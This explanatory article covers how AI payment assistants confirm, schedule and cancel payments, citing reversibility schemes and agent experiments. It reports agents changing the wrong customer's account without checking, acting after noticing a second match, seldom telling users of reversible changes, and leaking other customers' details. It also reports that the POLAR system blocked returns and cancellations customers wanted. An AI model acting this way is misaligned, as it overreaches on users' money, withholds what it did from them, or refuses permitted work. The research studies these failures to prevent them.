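# How AI assistants should confirm, schedule, change and cancel payments

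## How an assistant makes a payment, and when the payment becomes final

An AI assistant that can make payments acts on a user's accounts by turning requests in ordinary language into orders to a bank, a card network or another payment service. Banks have offered chat assistants for years, but most of those only answered questions. By late 2026, some assistants could order real transfers and purchases. People often delay, change or withdraw their requests, but payment systems work from one exact instruction, and payments are hard to reverse once made.

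Without an assistant, the customer specifies the payment exactly. In a UK banking app, the customer picks a payee, types an amount, chooses a date, reads a "Check and confirm" screen and taps "Schedule payment" (Ulster Bank, *How do I schedule a payment?*). With an assistant, a sentence replaces most of these steps, which could save some time. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a Malaysian bank's assistant, puts an ordinary app transfer at five to eight screens and 30 to 45 seconds. However, the software then has to infer the payee, amount and date from the customer's words.

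Suppose a user in the UK tells the assistant on Monday, "Pay Sam Rivera £900 rent on Friday." On Wednesday the user adds, "make it next Monday", which is five days away. On Sunday evening, a few hours before the payment is due, the user writes, "actually, leave it." That last message could naturally mean "do not pay". It could also mean "keep the payment on Monday", perhaps because the user had thought about moving the date again and decided against it.

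### From a message to a settled payment

Chua and colleagues describe each step inside Ryt AI, Ryt Bank's assistant, which gives a good idea of how a message like Monday's is handled. One language model screens the message for abuse. Another sorts it into one of six categories, such as a payment, a question about past transactions or a general question about the bank. A payment model then pulls out five fields: the recipient's name, the bank, an account number or other identifier, the amount and a reference. If something is missing or unclear, the assistant asks the user.

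Fixed rules then check that the amount is above zero and that Ryt supports the chosen bank. Ryt's systems check the payment against the balance, the transfer limits and the money-laundering rules. The user sees a summary and chooses Approve, Decline or Edit. For transfers between people, the user must also pass two-factor authentication if the payment or the day's total exceeds RM250, a little under £50.

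The resulting structured request is a tool call, a message from the assistant to other software, such as "schedule transfer" with a payee, an amount and a date. Ryt's published format would have trouble with the rent because it has no field for a date. None of its six categories covers changing or cancelling a payment either. The assistant also discards the conversation when the session ends, so it wouldn't know which payment Wednesday's "make it next Monday" referred to unless it could find the waiting payment in the bank's records. This 2025 design was meant for the simpler task of sending one payment immediately, within one conversation, and the bank may have changed it since.

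Suppose the user's own bank does support dates. On Monday the bank checks that the person approving is the account holder, accepts the order and holds it. On Friday it takes £900 from the account and sends it to Sam's bank, normally through Faster Payments, the UK's system for near-instant transfers, and Sam's bank credits Sam. A payment like this passes through several stages:

- Draft: the assistant has filled in the details, but the bank has no order yet, and the user can change anything.
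- Scheduled: the bank has accepted the order and is holding it for a later date. The user can still change or cancel it until the cut-off, the last moment at which the bank allows this.
- Submitted: the bank has sent the payment on its way, or a merchant has charged the card.
- Settled: the money has reached the recipient's side and the payment system treats the payment as complete.
- Refunded or disputed: the recipient has sent money back, or the payer has formally asked for it back. The original payment stays on the record either way.

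A payment for immediate execution skips the scheduled stage, and most payments never reach the last one.

A payment becomes final when the payer can no longer withdraw it. After that, the money comes back only through a refund, a dispute or the recipient's consent. The timing depends on the kind of payment. The payer can cancel a scheduled bank transfer until a cut-off, which UK law sets at the end of the working day before the payment date unless the bank allows longer, and the transfer becomes final once the bank sends it. An instant transfer becomes final within seconds of the payer's approval, after which the payer's bank can ask for the money back but generally cannot take it. The payer cannot withdraw a card purchase once the merchant has charged the card, but the merchant can refund it and the cardholder can dispute it, often for months. A cryptocurrency payment becomes final once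 the network has confirmed it, and usually only the recipient can then send the money back.

For the rent, which is scheduled for a Monday, the cut-off normally falls on the Friday before. By Sunday evening the user may already have lost the right to cancel, even though the money has not moved and the app still shows the payment as pending.

In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) divide the payment process into three layers. In the first, an AI system works out what the user intends. The second applies fixed rules on consent, limits and compliance. The third settles the payment, carrying out approved instructions "without modification, optimization, or reinterpretation". They recommend confining the AI mostly to the first layer, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input, whereas authorization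 and settlement have to be predictable. Not every existing system follows this design.

That separation stops a confused assistant from exceeding a limit or paying a sanctioned account, but it does much less to prevent mistakes when the assistant misreads a request. An order to send £900 to the wrong Sam Rivera is still valid, and once settled, the payment is as final as one to the right person.

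It is hard to say how often assistants misread payments in practice. Chua and colleagues report hallucinations, meaning made-up or incorrect output, in fewer than 1.5% of logged cases at Ryt, mostly in the part of the system that answers general questions. The bank tolerates a rate of at most 0.5% for transfers and bill payments, but they give no measured rate for transfers alone. Ryt AI handles about 80,000 transactions a month, so a 0.5% error rate would leave 400 errors a month for the later checks and the user to catch.

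### Confirmation, authentication and authorization

Confirmation is a pause in which the user sees a specific payment and must accept it before it happens. Authentication is proof that the person approving the payment is the account holder, for example by fingerprint or passcode. It does not show that this person understood the payment or still wants it. Authorization is the payer's consent, which can cover one payment or, in advance, a class of payments. A mandate is a recorded advance authorization that states what an assistant may pay for, within what limits and until when.

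Banking apps often use a single gesture both to verify who is holding the phone and to approve the payment, which makes the two steps easy to confuse. Revolut's *Ask, and AIR makes it happen* (2026) says the company's assistant cannot perform sensitive actions without biometric approval, so a fingerprint does both. Ryt separates the steps. For the day's first transfer, sending RM200 to a friend takes only a tap on Approve, while sending RM300 takes the tap and a second factor.

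Authorization legally ties a payment to the payer, and assistants can complicate it. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that most payment regimes require a payment order to be traceable to an authorized instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. An assistant with a broad mandate may make payments without a specific instruction for each one. The law firm Pinsent Masons sees a similar mismatch in the UK's "strong customer authentication" rules, whose drafters had human-initiated payments in mind.

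A payment can pass two of these checks and still be unwanted. On Monday the user approves the £900 payment with a fingerprint, which authenticates the user, and consents to it, which authorizes the payment. If Wednesday's message never reaches the bank, the money leaves on Friday and the bank's records are all in order. An added confirmation on Monday would not have helped, because the payee, amount and date were correct and the user still wanted the payment then.

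The rent can go wrong in three ways:

- The assistant makes the wrong payment. The £900 goes to another Sam Rivera among the user's saved payees, or the amount is wrong. A good confirmation has its best chance here, since the mistake is already there to see when the user approves.
- The assistant makes the right payment at the wrong time. The money goes to the right Sam on Friday, although the user had moved it to Monday. If the user was waiting for wages, the account may now be overdrawn.
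- The assistant makes a payment the user no longer wants. The user meant "do not pay" on Sunday and the £900 leaves on Monday anyway. Whether any of it comes back is then probably up to Sam.

If the assistant instead cancels the payment when the user meant "keep it as it is", Sam does not get the rent and the user is in arrears without knowing it. So an assistant cannot avoid harm just by stopping the payment whenever it is in doubt.

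### What assistants could do with money in late 2026

Some products let the assistant buy things from a merchant for the user, usually by card, so a refund or a dispute remains possible afterwards. Others move money between accounts, where an instant transfer is final in seconds. Paying the rent falls into the second group.

The best-known services handle checkout. Davidovic and Tourpe list several as of April 2026, including Instant Checkout in OpenAI's ChatGPT and Amazon's "Buy for Me", which completes purchases on other companies' websites. Google launched a standard in January 2026 that lets people buy from shops such as Etsy and Wayfair within its search engine and its Gemini assistant. According to the Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, Visa included the UK in the first phase of its own programme in March, and American Express launched the first card-scheme protection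 for purchases by agents in April.

The law firm Freshfields (2026) describes a typical request to book a holiday to Argentina below a set price and pay with whichever card earns the most rewards. The user states a goal and leaves the merchant, the card and the moment of payment to the agent. Davidovic and Tourpe observe, however, that people still usually review and finalise such purchases.

Products also come and go quickly. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes a tool that operated websites for the user and asked for confirmation before high-impact actions. The page also says the tool is no longer available, and OpenAI now directs people to its successors, ChatGPT Work and a cloud browser.

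Assistants that move money between accounts mostly belong to the bank that holds the account. Ryt AI, for example, had more than 50,000 users by 2025. In the UK, Starling (2026) launched an assistant in March that sets up automatic transfers and helps organise bill payments. In August, Starling (2026) announced a tool that moves a percentage of a small business's transactions into a pot for tax. Every specific transfer in the two announcements goes into one of these pots, which Starling calls Spaces. Spaces are part of the customer's own account, so a mistake leaves the money with the customer, whereas a mistaken payment to someone else would not. Both announcements focus on setting up transfers and do not mention changing or cancelling them.

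In April 2026, Revolut began offering its assistant, AIR, to 13 million UK customers. Revolut advertises that they can use it to pause recurring payments, freeze a card and buy mobile data for a trip. Other bank assistants still leave customers to make payments themselves. For example, Ulster Bank's *Meet Cora, your AI Assistant* offers to show people how to make a payment.

Assistants from outside the bank have less access. The trade publication PYMNTS reported in *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) that JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab said within one week in October 2026 that outside AI agents cannot move their customers' money. The banks let authorized connections read balances. The Brazilian bank PicPay likewise connected its accounts to Anthropic's Claude to let customers check financial information, according to PYMNTS's *PicPay Launches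 Anthropic Claude Integration for Banking Inquiries* (2026). Ant International, however, offers a business account that agents can use to move money under set permissions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). So for now, the user with rent to pay is most likely talking to their own bank's assistant.

UK regulators expect this to change. In July the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), which foresees AI systems that start transactions and carry out decisions within agreed parameters. In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of firms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms should work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, what consents are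 in place and what the agent may do. The FCA also asks them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so.

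## Rating actions by whether they can be undone

An assistant that reads a bank balance leaves nothing to undo, but if it sends £900 to the wrong person, the user may never get the money back. Software that sits between an assistant and its tools can use this difference to decide which tool calls need the user's approval. It has to rate each call before the assistant makes it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of calls, from R0 for those with no effect to R4 for irreversible ones. R2 relies on compensation, a later action that makes up for an earlier one without erasing it, such as a refund less a fee.

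| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing, such as reading a balance. | Act alone. |
| R1, restorable | The assistant or user can put everything back exactly as it was. | Act, then tell the user. |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to a result the user accepts, at a limited and predictable cost. | Ask, or stay within a budget the user approved in advance. |
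| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort. | Ask every time. |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the consequence or make up for it. | Never act alone. |

The user can still explicitly authorize an R4 call. The classes are based on what the assistant requested, so they do not cover the risk that a faulty tool does something else.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies actions differently, using four classes with no equivalent of R3. It counts a settled payment as irreversible and a ticket that the buyer can cancel for a fee as compensable.

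### How the software picks a class

To count as R1, a call has to meet three requirements:

- A version history, or a copy saved just before the call, holds the earlier state in full.
- Whoever undoes the call already has the power to restore that state without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

An operator can sometimes lower a call's rating to R1 by saving a copy first. Waghmare and Sufi don't allow this for payments, because a copy doesn't bring the money back. A bank statement may show the exact balance before a transfer, but the customer can't use it to restore that balance. Posting a public message also isn't R1 just because the message can be deleted, since people may have read it.

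The same tool can be harmless or harmful depending on its arguments, the details the assistant fills in. A file-editing tool might change nothing when the assistant asks for a preview and overwrite the file when it asks to save. Waghmare and Sufi give each tool the class of its broadest effect, then add rules for narrower uses that deserve a different class. The software applies the first rule that matches, and if an argument is missing or unexpected, the tool normally keeps its original class. A rule that lowers the class has to identify a use known to be safe. Checking that a database command begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, is not enough, because such a command can also run functions that change things.

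A tool that the software does not recognise gets R4, unless it comes from a trusted source with labels of its own. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to tools, allows tools to carry such labels. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post describes four yes-or-no labels for whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether the tool reaches outside systems. By default, the standard treats an unlabelled tool as the riskier case on all four. A dishonest developer can label a tool read-only when it deletes files, so applications should not rely on labels from untrusted sources.

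Waghmare and Sufi's software uses trusted labels to assign each tool a class. Read-only tools are R0, and any other tools that reach outside systems are R4. The remaining tools are R3 if they are destructive and R1 if they are not. No combination of labels produces R2, because no label can indicate that a refund or other compensation exists.

Assuming the worst about unlabelled tools is safe but leads to many more questions, because useful labels are rare. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools and found that only 12.9% carried a meaningful label on whether their changes were destructive. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated what would happen if 25 applications asked before using any tool not labelled safe. Destructive tools would lack enforced human approval in 5.4% of their pairings with applications,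 down from 60.7%. However, the applications would also ask about 82.6% of the tools that had looked destructive but were not, up from 32.5%.

### How consistent the ratings are

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, with help from AI. They put 333 in R0, 115 in R4 and the other 88 in the three classes in between. For 481 of the tools, they could also work out a class from the tool's own labels. The two ratings differed for 118 of these, or about a quarter. The class based on the labels was higher for 85 tools and lower for 33. Ten tools rated as irreversible in the registry had labels marking them as read-only.

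These disagreements do not always matter in practice, since the assistant has to ask first under both R3 and R4. But for 61 tools, they changed whether it would have to ask. Going by the labels, the assistant would ask before using 41 tools that the registry rates as safe enough to use without asking, and would not ask before using 20 that the registry rates as riskier.

The registry is a draft, so Sufi reviewed 150 of its ratings. He left two payment-related tools unrated for lack of information, one for setting up a recipient and one for converting currency. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry's, 67 were higher and six were lower.

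The 51% measures how often the two sets of ratings agree. Waghmare and Sufi explain that it doesn't measure accuracy, because that would require a set of answers known to be right, and neither set qualifies. Sufi, a co-author, approved AI-proposed ratings for 139 of the tools in batches. At least one proposal was wrong because the AI had overlooked an option that writes to a file. Many of the disagreements also came from different assumptions, for example about whether an outsider might have noticed a change or who would be able to reverse it. The result shows that the definitions leave a lot of room for interpretation.

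The disagreement was worst for R1. Sufi's review kept 30 of the 34 R4 ratings in the sample but only one of the registry's 31 R1 ratings, and it moved the other 30 to a higher class. This is a problem because an assistant may make an R1 change first and tell the user afterwards. A simpler question seems to get more consistent answers. Yao and colleagues had AI models label tools only as destructive or not, and two human reviewers agreed with 51 of the 56 labels they felt sure about. Sending money counts as destructive, so the hard cases for payments are mostly about scheduling, changing and cancelling.

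### Searching for a way to undo the action

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, take a different approach. Their software, POLAR, searches for a sequence of actions that would undo a call. An expert first records how the tools in a field relate to each other, for example that one tool reverses another. When an assistant proposes a change, POLAR looks up the current state of the accounts or bookings, works backwards through the proposed calls and looks for a step that would undo each one. It scores each step as follows:

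- An exact inverse scores φ(u) = w.
- A compensating step scores φ(u) = w × (1 − w_loss).
- An irreversible action scores φ(u) = 0.

Here u is the undoing step and φ(u) is its score, from 0 to 1. The weight w (0 < w ≤ 1) is the expert's confidence in the recorded relation. The loss w_loss (0 ≤ w_loss < 1) represents what the user does not get back, such as a cancellation fee. A change that is reversible only under a condition scores w while the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

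A sequence's score is that of its weakest step, so one irreversible action brings it to 0. The version of POLAR that Kang and colleagues tested blocks a change unless it finds a complete sequence scoring at least 0.80. If w is 0.95 and w_loss is 0.10, a compensating step scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 and passes. If w_loss is 0.20, the score is 0.76 and POLAR blocks the change.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six AI models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. On shop tasks, five of the six models did worse with POLAR, including one whose score fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

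The retail losses probably came from blocking actions customers wanted. POLAR often refused returns, exchanges and the cancellation of pending orders, because the expert's records listed them as having effects outside the system. It blocked 1,745 calls in total, but Kang and colleagues did not label which would have been harmful, so the number of correct refusals is unknown.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. One stripped-down version of POLAR accepted only exact inverses, and the airline records contained none, so it refused almost every change. The model tested gained 0.087 with this version and 0.080 with the full one, although each figure comes from a separate set of runs. Perhaps the weaker models made so many bad changes that refusing nearly all changes helped.

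Strict blocking is a poor fit for payments. Sending the rent scores 0, so POLAR would block it every time, even when the user had just asked for it. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user instead of blocking the action, but their surviving records were too inconsistent to report how well it worked.

### Rating the rent payment

Suppose the user's bank follows the rule in NatWest International's *Is there a cut off point for cancelling a payment?*, which lets customers change or cancel a scheduled payment until 6.20pm on the working day before. The rent is due on the day for which the payment is scheduled. Under Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, the four possible actions would probably rate as follows:

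| Action | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule £900 for Friday | R1: the user can delete the order. | R3 after 6.20pm on Thursday if bank staff can still stop it, and R4 once the bank sends the money. |
| Move it to next Monday | R1: the user can move it back. | R2 on Friday, when the user can cancel the Monday order and pay immediately. Higher if Friday passes and Sam had not agreed to the delay. |
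| Cancel it before the cut-off | R1 or R2: the user can order it again. | R2 if late rent costs a fixed fee, and up to R4 if Sam acts on the missed payment. |
| Send it now | R4: the bank cannot take the money back. | R4. |

The scheduled payment's rating changes from R1 to R4 without any new tool call. On Monday the user can delete the order without help, and Sam has received nothing. After 6.20pm on Thursday the user can no longer delete it in the app, and on Friday Sam has the money. Rescheduling the payment on Wednesday moves the cut-off to 6.20pm on Friday. POLAR's conditional relation could also represent this change, with a score of w before the cut-off and 0 afterwards.

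R4 is the safer class for sending the rent, because the software has to choose a class before it knows how the recipient will respond. The payment is arguably only R3, since Sam might agree to return the money if Sam is the landlord, but a stranger who received it would be much less likely to.

The software also needs the rules of the particular bank. CAF Bank's cut-off for future-dated payments is 3pm on the working day before. Coutts' *When is the deadline for cancelling a standing order payment?* allows customers to cancel a standing order up to and including the day before, so a customer paying rent that way could still cancel on Sunday. Barclays' *How much notice do I need to give to cancel standing orders* sets the deadline at 5.30pm on the working day before, and tells customers who miss it to contact a branch or telephone banking. At AIB (NI), according to *Can I cancel a bill payment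 which I have already made?*, customers have to phone an adviser between 9am and 5pm to cancel a future-dated bill payment, and the bank says only that it may be able to help. Scheduling a bill payment there is arguably R3 from the start, because undoing it always requires another person.

Waghmare and Sufi's records have an optional field for how long an action stays reversible, which could hold such a cut-off. The software would still have to check the clock and the bank's calendar each time, because an action's class may be correct on Wednesday but wrong by Friday night.

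Cancelling a payment can also be irreversible. If the £900 were the balance on a holiday flat, the owner could let the flat to someone else within minutes, and paying again would not get it back. POLAR's airline records partly reflect this by classing rebooking after a cancellation as compensation rather than an exact inverse, because it creates a new reservation. Likewise, a user who cancels the rent can pay it a week later, but it will still be late.

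Suppose the bank still allows cancellation when the user writes the ambiguous "actually, leave it" on Sunday evening. If the assistant cancels by mistake, the user can still pay Sam on Monday, but if it wrongly leaves the payment alone, the money is gone. A mistaken cancellation is therefore easier to fix, but only if the user finds out before the rent is late. Neither scheme accounts for this difference, because both rate tool calls and an assistant that does nothing makes no call.

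Zhai and colleagues argue that a better AI model cannot make a completed action easier to undo, and that only different tools or a different order of work can. They suggest delaying irreversible steps where possible. Delaying a payment by even an hour would give the user some time to notice a mistake and cancel, if the bank allowed cancellation during that hour.

### Where reversibility is a poor guide to harm

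A mistake can do damage before anyone corrects it. If an assistant moves £900 into the user's own savings, the user can move it back in seconds, but by then a mortgage payment may have failed. Waghmare and Sufi accept that even compensable actions can cause serious harm, and they intend the classes to work alongside spending limits and other checks.

Knowing that an action is reversible may also make some assistants less careful. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports tests in which agents had incomplete information about the records they were acting on. In one test, four of 13 agents went ahead more often, by 21 to 44 percentage points, when the researchers made the action reversible. In another, 12 agents went ahead, and 11 of them told the user in at most half of those runs. This undermines the R1 policy of acting first and telling the user afterwards, because a user who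 never hears that the rent has moved will not move it back before the cut-off.

Undoing one change can also destroy another. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the original state exactly, but it also deleted the new row. The same could happen with the rent if the user raises the amount to £950 in the app on Thursday, after the assistant has moved the date. Restoring an old copy of the order would change the amount back to £900. Waghmare and Sufi avoided such losses by checking for later changes first and not undoing the action if they found any.

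Other people's decisions can also prevent an agent from fully undoing an action. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a €1,500 travel budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. It notices the overspend and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. They also describe "phantom compensation", in which someone reacts to an action before the agent undoes it, and the effects of the reaction remain. If a mistaken cancellation of the rent made Sam miss a loan payment, paying the £900 on Tuesday would not remove Sam's late fee. Getting a refund would also require Sam's cooperation.

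Irreversible calls seem to be rare across all uses of AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls were irreversible, although an AI model judged each call separately and nearly half the calls were for software engineering. The share would be far higher for an assistant that mainly sends money. Reversibility alone would also treat a £5 transfer to a regular payee the same as a £900 transfer to a new one, so a rule for when to ask should also consider the size and likelihood of a mistake.

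## Identifying which payment or payee the user means

The request "Cancel the payment to Sam Rivera" is clear only if exactly one pending payment fits it. Suppose the user has two saved payees called Sam Rivera, a landlord and a friend. The landlord is due to receive £900 in rent on Friday, and the friend is due to receive £45 for concert tickets the following Wednesday. The request fits both payments, but an assistant that has found only one of them has no obvious reason to doubt that it is the right one.

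Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition, something a speaker takes for granted. People usually accept each other's presuppositions unless something contradicts them. An assistant can do better by checking the bank's records before it acts. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Yue Zhao and colleagues use this idea to define when an assistant knows enough to go ahead.

### When the assistant may act

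Zhao and colleagues call an action "licensed" if every assumption behind it meets at least one of three conditions:

- Settled: the assistant has seen that the assumption holds. For example, a search that lists every matching payment returns only one.
- Resolved: the assistant has asked the user about the assumption, and the user has either settled the matter, for example by picking a payment, or told the assistant to go ahead anyway.
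- Disclosed: the assistant has told the user about the assumption while the action can still be undone.

In symbols, an action a is licensed if and only if, for every claim φ in Π(u):

σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ Q_a ∩ V_a, or φ ∈ D_a

Here u is the user's instruction and Π(u) is the set of claims it relies on. Each claim φ is the set of possible situations in which it is true, and σ is the set of situations that fit everything the assistant has observed. So σ ⊆ φ means that φ is true in every situation the assistant has not ruled out. Q_a contains the claims the assistant has asked the user as open questions, V_a contains those the user has decided in favour of the action or waived, and D_a contains those the assistant has disclosed in time.

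If a search returns both the £900 and the £45 payments, more than one payment fits the user's description. If it returns only the £45 payment but may have missed others, there could still be more than one match. In both cases the assistant has to look further, ask the user, or make a change it can undo and tell the user it isn't sure which payment they meant.

The standard doesn't depend on how likely a second match is, so it can require the assistant to ask a question that almost always turns out to be unnecessary. Anyone setting a general rule for when to ask has to weigh this drawback.

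### Why a more careful assistant may not help

Suppose the assistant's search tool returns only one payment, even when several match. One customer has a single pending payment to Sam Rivera, and another has two. If the tool's replies look the same for both customers, the assistant has the same information at every step, so it must be equally likely to cancel without asking in both cases.

Zhao and colleagues prove this for any assistant. Let α_w(π) be the probability that an assistant with policy π acts in situation w before asking the user anything. If every permitted lookup returns results with the same probabilities in w and w′, then:

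α_w(π) = α_w′(π)

If the results differ slightly, the two probabilities can also differ slightly, by at most the total variation distance between the two sets of transcripts. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of possible transcripts, between a set's probability in one situation and its probability in the other.

The same holds for safeguards. A line in the prompt urging caution, or a second program that reviews each call, makes the assistant act less often by the same amount in both situations, so it blocks as many correct cancellations as wrong ones. To tell them apart, the assistant needs either a lookup that shows something new or an answer from the user.

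### What models did when two records matched

Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 task templates across 14 domains to test models. A typical instruction was to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. Each model had a search tool, a tool for opening a record and a tool for one irreversible action, along with a one-sentence description of its role. The researchers ran 36 earlier models and three of the newest available in October 2026, usually 80 times each per condition. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model acted without asking first.

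| What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| One of two, with no warning | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| One of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
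| Both records | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When nothing indicated that there was a second record, even the newest models acted almost as often as they did with a single match. This is expected from the proof, and it is a problem with the search tool more than with the models.

The count is more informative because it shows that a second record exists. Even so, 23 of the 36 earlier models acted in more than half of their runs, compared with six when the search listed both records. Most could report the count correctly when asked for it separately, and some acted even after mentioning it in their reasoning.

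The models could have found the second record with one more search. The earlier models acted in 8% of runs when they opened it and in 74% when they did not. The models chose whether to open it, so part of this gap may come from some being more cautious in general. The three newest models opened the second record every time and never acted. More reasoning also seems to help. At low effort, gpt-oss-120b opened the second record in 8% of runs and acted in 95%. At high effort, it opened the record in 95% of runs and acted in 3%.

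The newest models were cautious when a search result came with a note that other records might match, but they were just as cautious when there was only one record, acting in 4%, 13% and 6% of those runs. If a bank attached such a note to every search, the assistant would ask a question nearly every time. With a count or a full list of matches, the assistant can ask just in the cases where two records match.

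The researchers also tried a prompt telling models not to choose for the user if several records fit. Among the earlier models, it cut the rate of acting from 54% to 9% when the search gave a count. However, 16 of these 36 models then acted in at most a quarter of runs even when the search listed a single match. Only seven distinguished between a single match and several.

Two-part requests caused trouble even when models could see both matching records. When the first part named a record that was easy to identify, 29 of the 36 earlier models went on to act on the ambiguous second part in at least a third of runs. In 87% of the runs where models acted, they acted on both matches. At a bank, an assistant told to "cancel the gas bill, and cancel the payment to Sam" could stop two payments to Sam, one for rent and one for tickets.

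### When the user is mistaken

Users sometimes state assumptions that the records contradict. In another 16 tasks, the user asked for an action on one record and added a reason, such as "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." In some runs, the folder held one file.

Zhao and colleagues ran these tasks on 31 of the earlier models and averaged the results for the 27 that reliably acted when the user correctly said that the folder was empty. When that claim was false, these models acted in 28% of runs if the search gave a count of the contents and in 29% if it listed them. When the user made no such claim, they acted in 67% and 69% of runs, although doing so then broke no rule. The user's giving a reason apparently prompted the models to check it. The newest models never acted on a false claim.

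A false claim about other records had the opposite effect. When the user added "There is only one" but the search result gave a count of two, the 18 earlier models that reliably acted on a single match acted 78% of the time, up from 65% without the claim. The newest models again never acted. The earlier models may have checked claims against the record they were about to change but trusted claims about other records. But the two sets of tasks differed in several ways, so the experiments do not establish the cause.

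An undo function should make these mistakes less serious if the assistant discloses its doubt after acting, as the third condition allows. Some models acted more readily when they could undo the action, but few reliably told the user. Disclosure after acting is too late when the action can't be undone. When a cancellation was irreversible and the count was two, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after the cancellation had gone through.

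### When two customers share a name

A second matching record can also belong to a different customer. tau-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents, includes a shop whose lookup tool takes a name and zip code and returns the first matching customer. No two customers in the original data share both, so the test could not show whether agents would act on the wrong customer's record. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with matching details to 87 of the tasks and ran them with 13 earlier models, using another AI model to play the user.

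When the other customer came first in the shop's records, the agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning whether it was the right one. Claude Opus 5.5 changed the wrong account in 11 of 40 conversations, and GPT-6.1 sol in seven of 40. The earlier models made no such errors when the real customer came first.

The researchers then tried other lookups, with a simulated user who could give a street address if asked. These are the results for the 13 earlier models, with the rows for all matches averaged over both orders:

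| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's details | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one customer exists | – | – | 66.0% |
| First match, other customer first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| All matches | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| All matches, with house numbers partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Listing every match prevented most wrong changes but exposed one customer's data to another. Partly hiding the addresses worked better, but in about 64% of the conversations where this could be measured, agents named the other customer's street when they read out both streets for the user to choose from. The table's third column leaves out these disclosures.

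With the street check, the tool reports that two customers match, asks for a street address, and returns no account until the address fits exactly one of them. The two zeros follow from this design if the user tells the truth, so the useful finding is that the extra step did not reduce the share of completed tasks. Zhao and colleagues didn't test users who lied or did not know their street. Anyone who knows a customer's address could pass the check, so a shop or bank would still need authentication.

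Asking the user a question helps only if the answer can tell the records apart. When lookups did not check the street, the two newest models made 14 changes to the wrong account after expressing doubt about it. Ten of those changes followed an answer that could not have identified the account, and none followed an answer that did.

It isn't clear how often real tools leave out a second match. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools they had picked by hand. Of the tools that limited the number of results and didn't come from benchmarks, 40% didn't indicate that there were more, usually because the developer had dropped a signal that the underlying service provided. But nearly all of these returned at least ten records, enough to show two people called Sam Rivera. Only four of the 418 clearly returned just the first of several possible matches, and three of those came from benchmarks.

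A bank can list every match among a user's own payees, since the user is entitled to see them all. Checking a detail such as the payee's street makes more sense when the assistant searches other people's accounts, for example to find someone the user has never paid.

### Checking the name on the account

Banks already have a check for a related mistake, sending money to an account that belongs to someone else. In the UK it is called Confirmation of Payee. When a customer sets up a new payee, the customer's bank compares the name, sort code and account number with the details held by the payee's bank. According to Pay.UK's *FAQs*, published by the company that runs the service, there are four possible answers:

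- Yes: the details match.
- Close match: the name is similar, and the customer sees the actual name on the account.
- No: the name is wrong, and the bank advises the customer to contact the person they want to pay.
- Unavailable: the bank could not check, for example because the request timed out or the account does not exist.

The EU's version, Verification of Payee, became compulsory in the euro area on 9 October 2025. The other member states have until 9 July 2027, according to the European Central Bank. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains that the payer's bank sends the name and account number to the payee's bank and receives a similar set of answers. The payer can still make the payment after a mismatch, according to Service-Public, the French government's information site.

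The best evidence that the check works comes from the UK. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2022) reports that the share of Faster Payments that were misdirected fell by between a quarter and a third from the second quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2021. Pay.UK's *Confirmation of Payee the journey so far* reports a 53% fall in a different measure, the rate of claims to recover payments made in error.

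The check probably caused much of this fall, though the size of its effect is uncertain. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) found that errors began to fall when the first banks introduced the check and fell further as others joined. Banks joined at different times, so there was no clean before-and-after comparison. Banks also could not check the name in about 10–15% of cases, and some customers paid despite a warning. Coverage has since improved. The regulator's *Compliance report on Specific Direction 17* (2025) counts more than 320 participating organisations and over 2 million checks a day.

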